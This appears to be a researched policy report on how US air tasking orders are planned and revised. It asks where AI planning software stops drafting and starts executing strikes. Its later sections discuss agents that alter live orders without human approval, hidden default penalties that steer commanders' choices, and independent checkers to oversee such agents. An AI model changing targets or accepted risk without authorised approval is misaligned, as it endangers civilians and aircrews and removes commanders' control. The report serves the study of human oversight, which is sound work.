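Each wing picks out the entries for its own aircraft, and the crews work backward from the fixed times. In the invented bridge strike, the two F-15Es must meet their tanker at 01:10 and bomb the bridge at 02:10. The crews use those times to calculate when to take off, which route and altitudes to fly, and how much fuel they should have at each turn. They agree on shared timings with the escorts and the jamming aircraft, and check their route against the airspace control order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want very explicit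 instructions when aircraft from several bases or services fly together, and less detail when all the aircraft come from one base.

Once the joint force commander has approved the missions, the air component commander also passes the crews the authority to attack planned targets. This was the normal arrangement in U.S. Air Force targeting doctrine before the May 2026 revision. The crews must still follow the rules of engagement and the special instructions, but they don't normally need a second approval from the center before they bomb the bridge.

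### Who may change the order

In the combat operations division, each duty officer follows one type of aircraft or mission, such as F-15Es or tankers. When something goes wrong, the duty officer looks for alternatives, recommends one, and coordinates it with the affected wings, controllers and liaison officers. The senior offensive duty officer or the chief of combat operations approves the change, and a junior enlisted technician enters it into the software. Under the U.S. Air Force's manual for the center, the chief may have to go directly to the air component commander if a change alters, or appears to alter, the commander's guidance. The chief must also preserve records of all lethal actions so that lawyers can reconstruct them later.

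The air component commander can delegate the power to redirect aircraft to mission commanders at ground control posts or aboard radar planes, who can send a flight to a more important target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider it essential that the mission commanders tell the Air Operations Center each time they do this.

Permission to fly toward a new target is separate from permission to attack it. The air component commander may hold the authority to attack urgent targets and can delegate it to the center's director or the chief of combat operations. If the target wasn't in the order at takeoff, the crew may also need clearance from a controller outside the center, such as one aboard a radar plane or a soldier directing strikes from the ground. Only someone above the joint force commander can authorize attacks on certain sensitive targets.

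Keeping approval at a high level can mean losing the chance to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *An Air War Like No Other* (2002) recounts a report by the journalist Seymour Hersh about the first night of the war in Afghanistan. An armed Predator drone followed a convoy believed to be carrying Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, to a building. The drone's controller had to refer the decision to US Central Command's headquarters in Florida. General Tommy Franks, citing a military lawyer's objection, refused a full attack on the building. Hersh wrote that an operative later confirmed Omar had been in the convoy. But restaurants, homes and ordinary cars were hard to identify from the air, and the same caution could have saved civilians if their convoy had been mistaken for a target.

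### How much the order leaves open

The amount left to decide after publication depends mostly on how much the planners knew about the target.

| Target | Usually settled before takeoff | Usually settled afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Target, aimpoints, weapons, aircraft, time and support | Small adjustments, or whether to cancel |
| On call | Likely targets, with aircraft and weapons held ready for them | Whether and when to strike, and with which aircraft |
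| Unexpected | At most, which aircraft are waiting nearby and what they carry | The target, aimpoint, weapon, aircraft, support and acceptable risk |

For on-call targets, planners can keep aircraft on ground alert, load bombs on fighters assigned to guard airspace, or station a strike package and its tanker in the air. They can also set up "kill boxes" in advance, so that aircraft can attack targets inside these areas with less coordination.

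A target can move from one row of the table to another. In an example from the Air Force's targeting doctrine, a land commander wants a bridge destroyed at a set time to trap enemy troops. If the troops move faster than expected and are about to cross, the commander may need the bridge hit at once. The target and aimpoints are the same, but the staff must find an aircraft that can get there in time.

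In several campaigns, crews received most of their targets late. The figures for Afghanistan below come from the magazine's 2002 account and from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War Nobody Expected*. The figure for the 2003 invasion of Iraq comes from the US Air Force's official tally, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). The share for the war against the Islamic State comes from Smith's *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*.

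| Campaign | Share | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 80 percent | Targets that pilots received on the way |
| Afghanistan, within days of the start | Up to 90 percent | Sorties that struck emerging targets |
| Iraq, 2003 | 78 percent | Aimpoints struck in kill boxes or in close support of troops |
| Iraq and Syria, 2014–18 | 85 percent | Strikes using dynamic targeting |

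These shares are not directly comparable, and the Iraqi figure depends heavily on how dynamic targeting is defined. The official tally lists 156 missions against "time-sensitive" targets, a category limited to leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and another 686 against mobile or otherwise important targets, for which controllers redirected aircraft already in flight. That makes 842 missions, compared with 20,733 fighter and bomber sorties in the war, according to Air Force Magazine (2003). On this narrow definition, dynamic targeting was a small part of the effort. Most of the 78 percent came from pilots who took off for a kill box or an army unit, as the order required, and learned their exact target there.

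The order can therefore influence operations even when a large share of the targets come late. In November 2001, a B-52 bombed a Taliban outpost 19 minutes after an American controller passed on a request from Afghan allies, who had asked only for a strike within the next few days. Earlier planning had already put the bomber overhead with its bombs, and the staff had set up an engagement zone that included the outpost.

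Keeping aircraft waiting wastes sorties when targets are scarce. In the first three weeks of strikes against the Islamic State, American aircraft flew 949 combat sorties and released weapons on only 100 of them. Smith reports that the campaign became more effective after the air staff returned to planned targeting in late 2015, including attacks on the group's oil and cash. Most strikes over the whole war were still dynamic.

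### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Dynamic targeting involves the same basic work as planned targeting but may have to be done in minutes instead of days. The Air Force divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a mobile missile launcher appears at 01:30 on Day 10, which is 40 minutes before the bridge strike.

In the find step, a reconnaissance drone detects a vehicle in an area where analysts expected launchers. In the fix step, the staff points more sensors at the vehicle to identify it and locate it precisely enough for a weapon. They establish whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle it is and, if possible, what its crew intends. They also estimate how long it will stay within reach. In the track step, at least one sensor keeps following the vehicle. If the sensor loses it behind a hill, the staff has to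 fix its position again or even start over.

The target step can take the longest. The center's dynamic targeting cell checks the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the danger to civilians. One member works out a suitable weapon and aimpoint, while another looks for aircraft with the right bombs, enough fuel and protection against local defenses. The chief of the cell compares the options and recommends one to the senior officers on the floor.

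If they approve, the staff sends the order by voice or data link. The engage step includes confirming that the target is hostile and that the crew has received and understood the order. In the assess step, sensors check the result quickly, because a surviving launcher may drive away before a second attack. Public descriptions give about this much detail because the military services' shared manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

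The steps can overlap. An armed drone may find and fix a target at almost the same time and then attack it without waiting for another aircraft. The Air Force recommends working on steps in parallel and keeping all dynamic targets with one team. The lack of such a team slowed the search for dispersed Serbian forces in the 1999 Kosovo campaign. In 2003, according to Smith, a cell of 25 people developed more than 3,000 targets in three weeks and assigned more than 2,000 of them for attack. The number assigned is well above the official count of 842 missions, perhaps because one mission can attack several targets or the two counts use different definitions.

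The shorter timetable leaves less time to make a strike effective and safe. Staff may give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, or use whatever bomb the nearest aircraft carries. If controllers diverted the bridge bombers before they attacked, the aircraft's delayed-fuse bombs might be a poor choice against the launcher. The bombers may also arrive without a jammer. Smith links shortened timelines to higher-than-expected civilian casualties early in the Afghan war.

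Diverting an aircraft also leaves its original target unattacked, at least for the day. The staff has to tell the targeting team about both targets, or nobody will know to reschedule the original one.

### When a tanker drops out

Many changes start with a problem on the friendly side. Suppose a tanker can give 60,000 pounds of fuel and is due to refuel four strike aircraft that need 10,000 pounds each and two escorts that need 8,000 each. The group needs 56,000 pounds, which leaves 4,000 to spare. Then the tanker turns back with an engine fault, and the best replacement can give only 20,000.

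If the replacement tanker had 56,000 pounds of fuel to give and was on a nearby track, the duty officer could change the call sign, track, time and radio frequency, and the strike would go ahead as planned. With 20,000 pounds, the group is 36,000 pounds short. The replacement can refuel two strike aircraft with nothing left over, or one strike aircraft and one escort with 2,000 pounds left. There are six ways to pick two of the four strike aircraft and eight ways to pick one strike aircraft and one escort, and a program could list all 14 combinations instantly.

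The list doesn't show which option is better. If each strike aircraft has its own target, sending two leaves two targets unstruck, and sending one with an escort leaves three. Suppose each strike aircraft has a 10 percent chance of being shot down without an escort, while a strike aircraft and its escort each have a 2 percent chance when they fly together. Sending two without escorts loses 0.2 aircraft on average, compared with 0.04 for the escorted pair. The second strike adds an average loss of 0.16 aircraft, or about one aircraft for every six times a commander makes this choice. That may be acceptable to hit a missile launcher about to fire, but not to hit an empty warehouse.

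The officer can also move low-priority targets to a later day's order. For a high-priority target, the staff can take fuel from another mission, but that leaves a different group short.

The table separates changes that only update the record from changes that affect what the force strikes or how much danger it accepts.

| Change | Consequence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| New tanker frequency | None, once both crews have it | Bookkeeping |
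| New track and tanker, with enough fuel | None, if the group still reaches the target on time | Bookkeeping |
| Bridge strike 20 minutes later | Bombers arrive at 02:30, but the jamming stops at 02:25 | Decision about risk |
| Same strike without escorts | Bombers face enemy fighters alone | Decision about risk |
| Two strike aircraft instead of four | Some targets survive the day | Decision about targets |
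| Secondary target instead of primary | Different damage, and different people nearby | Decision about targets |

The field being changed doesn't reliably show how much the change matters. A new time can be harmless on one mission and dangerous on another, so software allowed to adjust times but not targets could still expose a crew to a missile battery. Before treating a change as administrative, the software would have to establish that the same aircraft can still strike the same targets with the same support and about the same danger. The Air Force's manual doesn't separate administrative changes from more serious ones, and an officer approves both before the technician enters them.

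### The cost of constant revision

Every change creates a new version of the order, and crews who act on different versions can fail to meet as planned. The bridge strike involves five entries: the bombers, the escorts, the jammer and two tankers. If each crew or flight has a 98 percent chance of receiving a change in time, and failures are independent, all five will receive it about 90 percent of the time. The chance that all five receive every one of ten such changes in time is about 36 percent. Sending the full current version each time would help, because crews would need only the latest message. But a pilot would then have to find the changes while flying.

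Changes can also cause airspace conflicts. If a strike moves by half an hour and a missile launch does not, the aircraft may cross the missile's path. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the staff managed an estimated 1,200 airspace measures a day, such as routes and restricted zones, but made only about 12 changes a day to the airspace control order. Over the 30 days counted, it also checked the airspace about 750 times for Tomahawk cruise missiles and 414 times for the Army's long-range missiles. Standing kill boxes and tanker tracks reduce such conflicts, since controllers can send different aircraft through them without redrawing the airspace.

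Too little planning can slow urgent strikes. The Field Artillery Association's *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC* warns Army staffs against treating all targeting as dynamic, because coordination then takes longer at the center that combines air and ground fire, and targets get away. The article concerns Army divisions, but air staffs also depend on airspace and priorities arranged beforehand.

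Allies add another set of approvals. If an American aircraft drops out, software might show that an allied one nearby has the right bombs and enough fuel, but the ally's government may apply different rules. Among its formal reservations to NATO's targeting doctrine, the United States rejects a presumption that, in cases of doubt, a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. A building could therefore be an acceptable target for one country's crew but not for another's. Liaison officers can settle such questions in advance for a planned target, but they have little time when the target changes during the mission. Passing on the question can also be slow. In the Kosovo campaign, NATO allies lacked fast, secure links with one another.

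### A continuously updated order

The staff already changes the published order throughout the day but still produces it on a daily cycle. Hannah Hunt of Kessel Run told Breaking Defense that the unit wanted a continuously adapting order, called the "Dynamic Tasking Order" or, within Kessel Run, "Continuous Airpower". A network of dispersed command sites would adapt the tasking faster than an enemy could respond.

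Units would probably read their tasks from a shared record that planners could update at any time. A late target would no longer have to wait for the next day's order or go through a separate process for urgent cases. Connected units would also stop working from old copies, although an aircraft that had lost its data link would still have one.

Because bombs and tankers would still take hours to prepare, a workable system would probably need a separate deadline for each commitment. Planners might fix the bomb load six hours before takeoff and the tanker two hours before, but leave the target open until the aircraft is in the air. Kill-box missions already work somewhat like this.

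Parts of the idea have had some use in KRADOS, which relies on shared data, and some testing in DASH 3, which posed single replanning problems. Neither shows how well hundreds of crews would cope with an order that changed all day. A useful test would count missed rendezvous, airspace conflicts and abandoned targets, as well as the time planners saved.

### Sending tasks directly to uncrewed aircraft

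The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to treat uncrewed aircraft much like crewed ones. Uncrewed aircraft heavier than 55 pounds should appear in the air tasking order, while smaller ones usually don't need to. For a large drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper, people on the ground read the entry, plan the flight and control the aircraft. With direct tasking, the center's software would send the task to software on the aircraft without going through a crew.

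Some of the communications needed to change an order after it is published exist. In 2001, bombers over Afghanistan received new target coordinates through a data network. Today, a coordinator in an air operations center's dynamic targeting cell can transmit taskings over Link 16, a military data link. The staff also issues a supplement to the order for network-enabled weapons, which can exchange data in flight.

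Removing the crew member who reads the task is the larger change. That person might notice that the bombs have the wrong fuse, that the tanker has moved, or that children are playing outside a supposed barracks. Software on the aircraft could catch some of these problems, but only if its developers anticipated them and the sensors could detect them.

Late changes are also riskier for uncrewed aircraft, which typically can't see and avoid others as a pilot can and so depend heavily on current airspace instructions. Many also need a nearly continuous radio link. Designers can program an aircraft to return to base when it loses contact, which is fairly safe but lets an enemy easily stop the mission by jamming the link. An aircraft programmed to continue might attack a target that the center has since canceled.

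The Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that could make direct tasking more practical. They are meant to fly with crewed fighters. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center reported that an experimental unit completed an exercise with the jets at Edwards Air Force Base in April 2026. In June, the Air Force awarded contracts to develop and produce the first generation, and it set up a competition among six suppliers of mission-autonomy software.

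The exercise is evidence that the Air Force is learning to operate these jets, but it doesn't show that an operations center's software can safely task them without a person in between. A pilot in a nearby fighter could assign the jets their tasks, and the center would continue to task the pilot. If the center tasked the jets directly, all six suppliers' programs would have to interpret each message the same way, including an order to abandon an attack.

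## Where drafting ends and execution begins

A draft plan binds nobody until an authorized person adopts it. Execution means carrying out an order that is in force. An agent that can both propose a change to the air tasking order and send it to an aircraft could be drafting or executing, depending on what its users permit.

### Five possible lines

The table shows five points in the hypothetical bridge strike where someone might draw the line between drafting and execution. In this example, software has taken over as much of the work as it could.

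| Line | What software could have settled by then | What a person could still stop afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's approval | The bridge's rank, the weapons, aircraft, route and support | Everything, since nothing has left the center |
| Publication | Also call signs, frequencies, exact times and airspace | Any mission, by amending the order |
| Loading into the aircraft's mission system | Also the flight path, aimpoint coordinates and fuse settings | The flight, if the crew or ground staff notice a fault |
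| Takeoff | Also late swaps of aircraft or tankers | The attack, by recalling or diverting the aircraft |
| Weapon release | Also a new target, sent by data link | Very little, although some weapons accept new instructions in flight |

The commander's approval is a good place to draw the line between drafting and execution, because it turns a proposal into an order and identifies someone who answers for it. Its weakness is that it covers many missions at once. If the air component commander hears a one-hour briefing on 300 missions, each mission gets an average of 12 seconds. The briefing also comes too early for dynamic targeting, so someone has to approve those strikes later.

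Publication makes the order binding on the squadrons but adds no new judgment about the strike. Software that transmits the plan is doing clerical work if the commander has approved it, but is giving orders if the commander has not.

Before a flight, crews or ground staff load the route, coordinates and weapon settings into the aircraft's computers. An F-15E's crew can read this data and raise objections. On an uncrewed jet, loading may be the last time anyone handles the plan, so it is a good point for a human check. But the jet can receive a new target by data link in mid-flight, so one check before departure would not be enough.

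Takeoff is easy to observe and is when the crew's exposure to danger begins, but it has little to do with the choice of target. Bombers from distant bases may leave before the center has published their order, and pilots on kill-box missions take off without a specific target.

Weapon release is usually the last chance to prevent the harm. If execution began only there, software could choose the target, the weapon and the acceptable danger to civilians and still count as drafting. The crew over the bridge at 02:10 might see a train on it but could not easily discover that the intelligence file was out of date. The cruise missiles that hit the school in Minab had no crew to notice either kind of problem.

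The important question at each of these five points is whether an authorized person has accepted this target and this danger. Acceptance can come at any of them, and a later change can undo it. US weapons policy and the law of war place their controls at different points in the process.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that act without an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may track them, rank them and time the shot.

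Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons are among the exceptions, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which is one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services needed to use them. A program that drafts air tasking orders has no weapon, so the directive most likely does not cover it. The Air Force calls an air operations center's equipment and software the Falconer weapon system, but the name alone would not bring a planning tool under a policy about selecting and engaging targets.

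The exclusion becomes doubtful once planning software can task an armed aircraft directly. Suppose the software picks a radar site and sends the coordinates to an uncrewed jet, which attacks without anyone reviewing the target. The jet is a weapon system, and together with the software it has selected and engaged a target without an operator. The directive should therefore apply to the combination, though its text does not address this case. If an operator had reviewed and selected the radar site first, the jet would be acting semi-autonomously.

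An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank does not qualify. An officer who told the software to attack any mobile launcher in a kill box would therefore not have selected the launchers it found.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor its 2012 predecessor makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. Allied wording is hardly more exact. A comparison in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", while NATO calls for appropriate judgment and care with clear human responsibility. None of these standards specifies how long a target must be reviewed.

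### US policy in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's most recent update. On June 5, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No revised text appears to be public yet, so the 2023 version is the best available guide to the rules.

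The order drew criticism for its speed. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgment. Noah Tan, writing for Just Security in July, thought the directive needed tighter definitions but not an overhaul. Tan noted that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" with the newer "agentic warfare".

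NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex and for a general policy on AI in national security systems, which is more likely than the directive to cover planning software. Secret rules on approving machine-made changes may therefore exist. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and correct them when necessary. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on, so a supplier could not stop a strike that way.

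Congress has considered going further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that records be kept of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to judge whether the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The rules were not yet law on October 15, when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft.

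The Air Force's own guidance on AI is *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, last published on April 8, 2025. According to the Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, the note stresses teamwork between people and machines and warns of biased data and cyberattacks. An appendix helps airmen assess whether and how to use an AI tool in their mission. The note advises users within Pentagon policy and does not appear to set a separate rule about which changes to an order an officer must approve.

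In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported the remark in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), but no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Even if both leaders meant the same thing, "involved" is a weak condition, because it covers a commander who approves 300 missions in an hour and a pilot who releases a bomb on coordinates chosen by software.

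### Article 57 and the duties of planners

The law of war puts duties on people much earlier than weapon release. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions an attacker must take in its Article 57. The main duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one;
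- choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians;
- refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. That duty lasts until the weapon can no longer be recalled. When Britain ratified the treaty, it stated that this duty applies only to people who have the authority and the practical ability to stop the attack.

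Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places duties on those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so a targeting team that nominates a bridge has duties even though the commander makes the decision. Software cannot take on a legal duty, so if it does the planning, the duties stay with the people who use its output. They would need to know enough about how the software checked the target to say that they did everything feasible to verify it.

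Better software could make those duties more demanding. Comparing old and new satellite images might once have taken an analyst half a day, so a staff short of time could reasonably have skipped it for some targets. Skipping it is harder to excuse if a program can do it in seconds.

The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and President Ronald Reagan declined to submit it to the Senate in 1987. Article 57 does not bind American planners as a treaty, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks, which covers most of what Article 57 requires. One difference affects software that generates options. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least, and the United States has taken the position that this rule is not customary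 law. Britain and many other allies are parties to the protocol, so a program serving a coalition might have to rank the same targets differently for different members.

### The view that planning software is a staff aid

Many US officials hold that software is only an aid as long as a commander approves what it proposes. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The *Law of War Manual* takes a similar approach to weapons, applying the rules on attacks to people because an object cannot have obligations. In NSPM-11, the White House defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a program cannot be part of it.

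Commanders have always chosen among options that other people prepared. Officers well below the air component commander already decide most pairings of aircraft and targets, and a major who drafts a plan to strike a bridge is not considered to have carried out the strike. On this view, a program that drafts the same plan has no greater role than the major. Commanders who cannot blame the program also have a reason to question it. If every draft counted as a use of force, a tool that checks targets against the no-strike list might need the same review as a missile, which would delay software that protects civilians.

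Approval can become a formality. In the first weeks of the war with Iran, a single team reviewing every target would have had less than three minutes for each. Reviewers with so little time can refuse a target but will seldom know when they should. Questioning a language model is also a less reliable check than questioning an officer, whose hesitation a commander can notice.

Defenders can reply that this is a problem of workload and training, which commanders can fix by approving fewer targets or adding reviewers. That reply is good if the command is willing to slow down, but weaker if it bought the software to strike more targets, because each added check reduces the speed gained.

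### The view that choosing the options is part of the decision

A program that selects and ranks the plans a commander sees may already have made part of the choice. Suppose destroying a bridge is worth 100 points. Plan A has an 83 percent chance of success and is expected to injure two villagers. Plan B has a 75 percent chance of success and an expected 0.2 injuries. For each expected injury, the program subtracts a penalty, which its developers have set to three points by default.

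Plan A then scores 77 (83 − 6) and plan B 74.4 (75 − 0.6). Two minor variants of plan A score 76 and 75. If the screen shows the three highest-scoring plans, the commander sees only plan A and its variants, and approves one without learning that a much safer plan exists. With a penalty of five points, plan B would come first, at 74 against 73. The default penalty therefore settles how much danger the villagers face before the commander chooses freely from the list.

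In US policy debates, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, comes closest to this view. It argues that the lethal decision occurs in the software commanding a drone, not in the drone itself, and that Directive 3000.09 should treat such software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. But its definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a program whose plans wait for approval would fall outside it. Article 57 offers broader support because it places duties on planners as well as on the person who decides.

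Critics can object that this reasoning applies too broadly. Human staffs also discard options before a briefing, and intelligence analysts influence which targets anyone considers. If influencing a decision amounts to making it, hundreds of people, and even the maps they use, would count as taking part in each strike, and there would be no useful line between drafting and execution.

A default penalty affects more plans than one officer's bias does, because it applies to every plan at every center that uses the program, and the commanders there may not know it exists. The remedies are also modest. The commander could set the penalty before planning starts, and the screen could show the best plan it would otherwise leave out. Records like those in the Senate committee's draft would let investigators see what the program had discarded.

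This shows that defaults need a commander's approval as much as plans do. The program still only drafts, because nothing happens if the commander rejects the whole list.

### The view that machines may revise orders within set limits

Some planners would let software change a live order without asking each time, within limits a commander has set in advance. Scale AI's proposed levels of authority for agents are a step toward this, and Kessel Run's continuously adapting order would probably need something similar. CSIS envisions people moving from direct control to supervision as autonomy expands, though it would also bring the software under weapons policy. The Department of Defense already accepts a version of this for defensive weapons, since a supervised system protecting a ship may engage incoming missiles without approval for each shot.

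Commanders routinely delegate by setting limits. They write rules of engagement, open kill boxes and let officers aboard radar planes redirect aircraft. A limit that a rested commander sets with a lawyer present may reflect better judgment than an approval given in 40 seconds at two in the morning. Delay is also harmful when a strike group is short of fuel, because it keeps burning fuel while waiting for someone to approve a new tanker.

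An officer with delegated authority usually knows what the commander was trying to achieve and can recognize a case that nobody foresaw. Software has only the limits written into it, and a series of permitted steps can add up to something the commander would have refused. For example, if a mission starts with a 2 percent chance of losing an aircraft and each revision may add up to one percentage point, six revisions could raise the chance to 8 percent without breaking the rule.

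Designers could prevent that by measuring each revision against the plan the commander approved, and by making the software pause for approval when the total change reaches the limit. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or get further input from an operator. Advance limits work well for changes to tankers and timings, because software can measure fuel, times and distances. They work much less well for new targets, which can require judging whether the people around a truck are soldiers.

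### A test for each change

A practical test can draw on each of these views and apply to a single change instead of a whole system. **Can a change made by the software alter who or what the force strikes, or the risk the force accepts, without new human approval?** If so, the software is carrying out part of the strike; otherwise, it is drafting or keeping records.

"Who or what" includes the aimpoint and any secondary target, because a different building may have different people next to it. It also includes removing a target from the day's order. "Risk" covers civilians, friendly troops and aircrews. Approval is fresh if a person with authority over that target or risk has seen the particular change and accepted it. A countdown that puts the change into effect unless somebody objects does not count as approval, because the officer may not have seen the change. A pilot's compliance does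 not count either, unless the commander has given that pilot authority to accept a new target or greater danger.

Some tolerance for added risk is necessary, because almost any change alters the danger slightly. A commander could permit changes that together add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the approved plan's chance of losing an aircraft. The software would have to estimate that chance, so simple rules about targets, support and timing would be a useful second check.

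Testers could apply the test before a center starts using a tool. They would list every part of the live order that the software can change by itself, then look for a realistic case in which such a change affects the target or the risk. A single such case means the tool fails the test. The center could still use it, but should treat it as part of a weapon, with the testing, legal review and senior approval that a weapon requires.

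Tanker-planning software such as Jigsaw is on the drafting side while it works on an unpublished plan, even if it builds the schedule automatically, as long as a human planner accepts the result. It could cross into execution if it were able to move tankers in the live order. Replacing one tanker with another that has the same fuel, track and time would be harmless. Moving a tanker's track 40 miles closer to enemy missile batteries would leave the bridge strike unchanged but put the tanker's crew in danger that no commander had accepted.

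Course-of-action generators like those in the DASH trials also count as drafting, however many plans they produce, because no plan takes effect until somebody adopts it. The danger with these tools is that somebody approves a bad plan. The test cannot detect this, because it only establishes that a person had the opportunity to refuse. That opportunity means little unless the screen shows the targets, the expected harm and the settings behind the ranking. A single button that both accepts a plan and sends it to the aircraft would be acceptable if the person pressing it had the necessary authority. If the top-ranked plan went out automatically after 60 seconds, the generator would be executing plans.

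An agent that issues revisions is the hardest case. Under the test, all three repairs suggested earlier for a broken tanker need approval. Dropping the escorts raises the danger to the bombers, taking fuel from another mission may leave that mission's target unstruck, and a delay may leave the bombers without jamming. The agent could draft these changes but should not send them without approval. It could safely send a change of radio frequency on its own, or assign a replacement tanker that meets the same aircraft at the same time and place with enough fuel.

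The agent should not judge which changes are harmless, since the error that produced a bad revision could also make that revision look safe to the agent. A separate checker with simple rules would be more dependable. It could let a change through only if the target, aimpoint, weapons, strike aircraft and support stay the same, every time stays within the approved window, and no aircraft enters new airspace. Any other change would go to the duty officer.

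Whether officers could keep up depends on how many changes the checker refers to them. At 500 changes a day, roughly the 1991 rate, an officer would receive one about every 14 minutes if a fifth needed approval, which is enough time to consider it. If four-fifths needed approval, one would arrive about every three and a half minutes, and approval could again become a formality unless the center added officers or reduced the number of changes.
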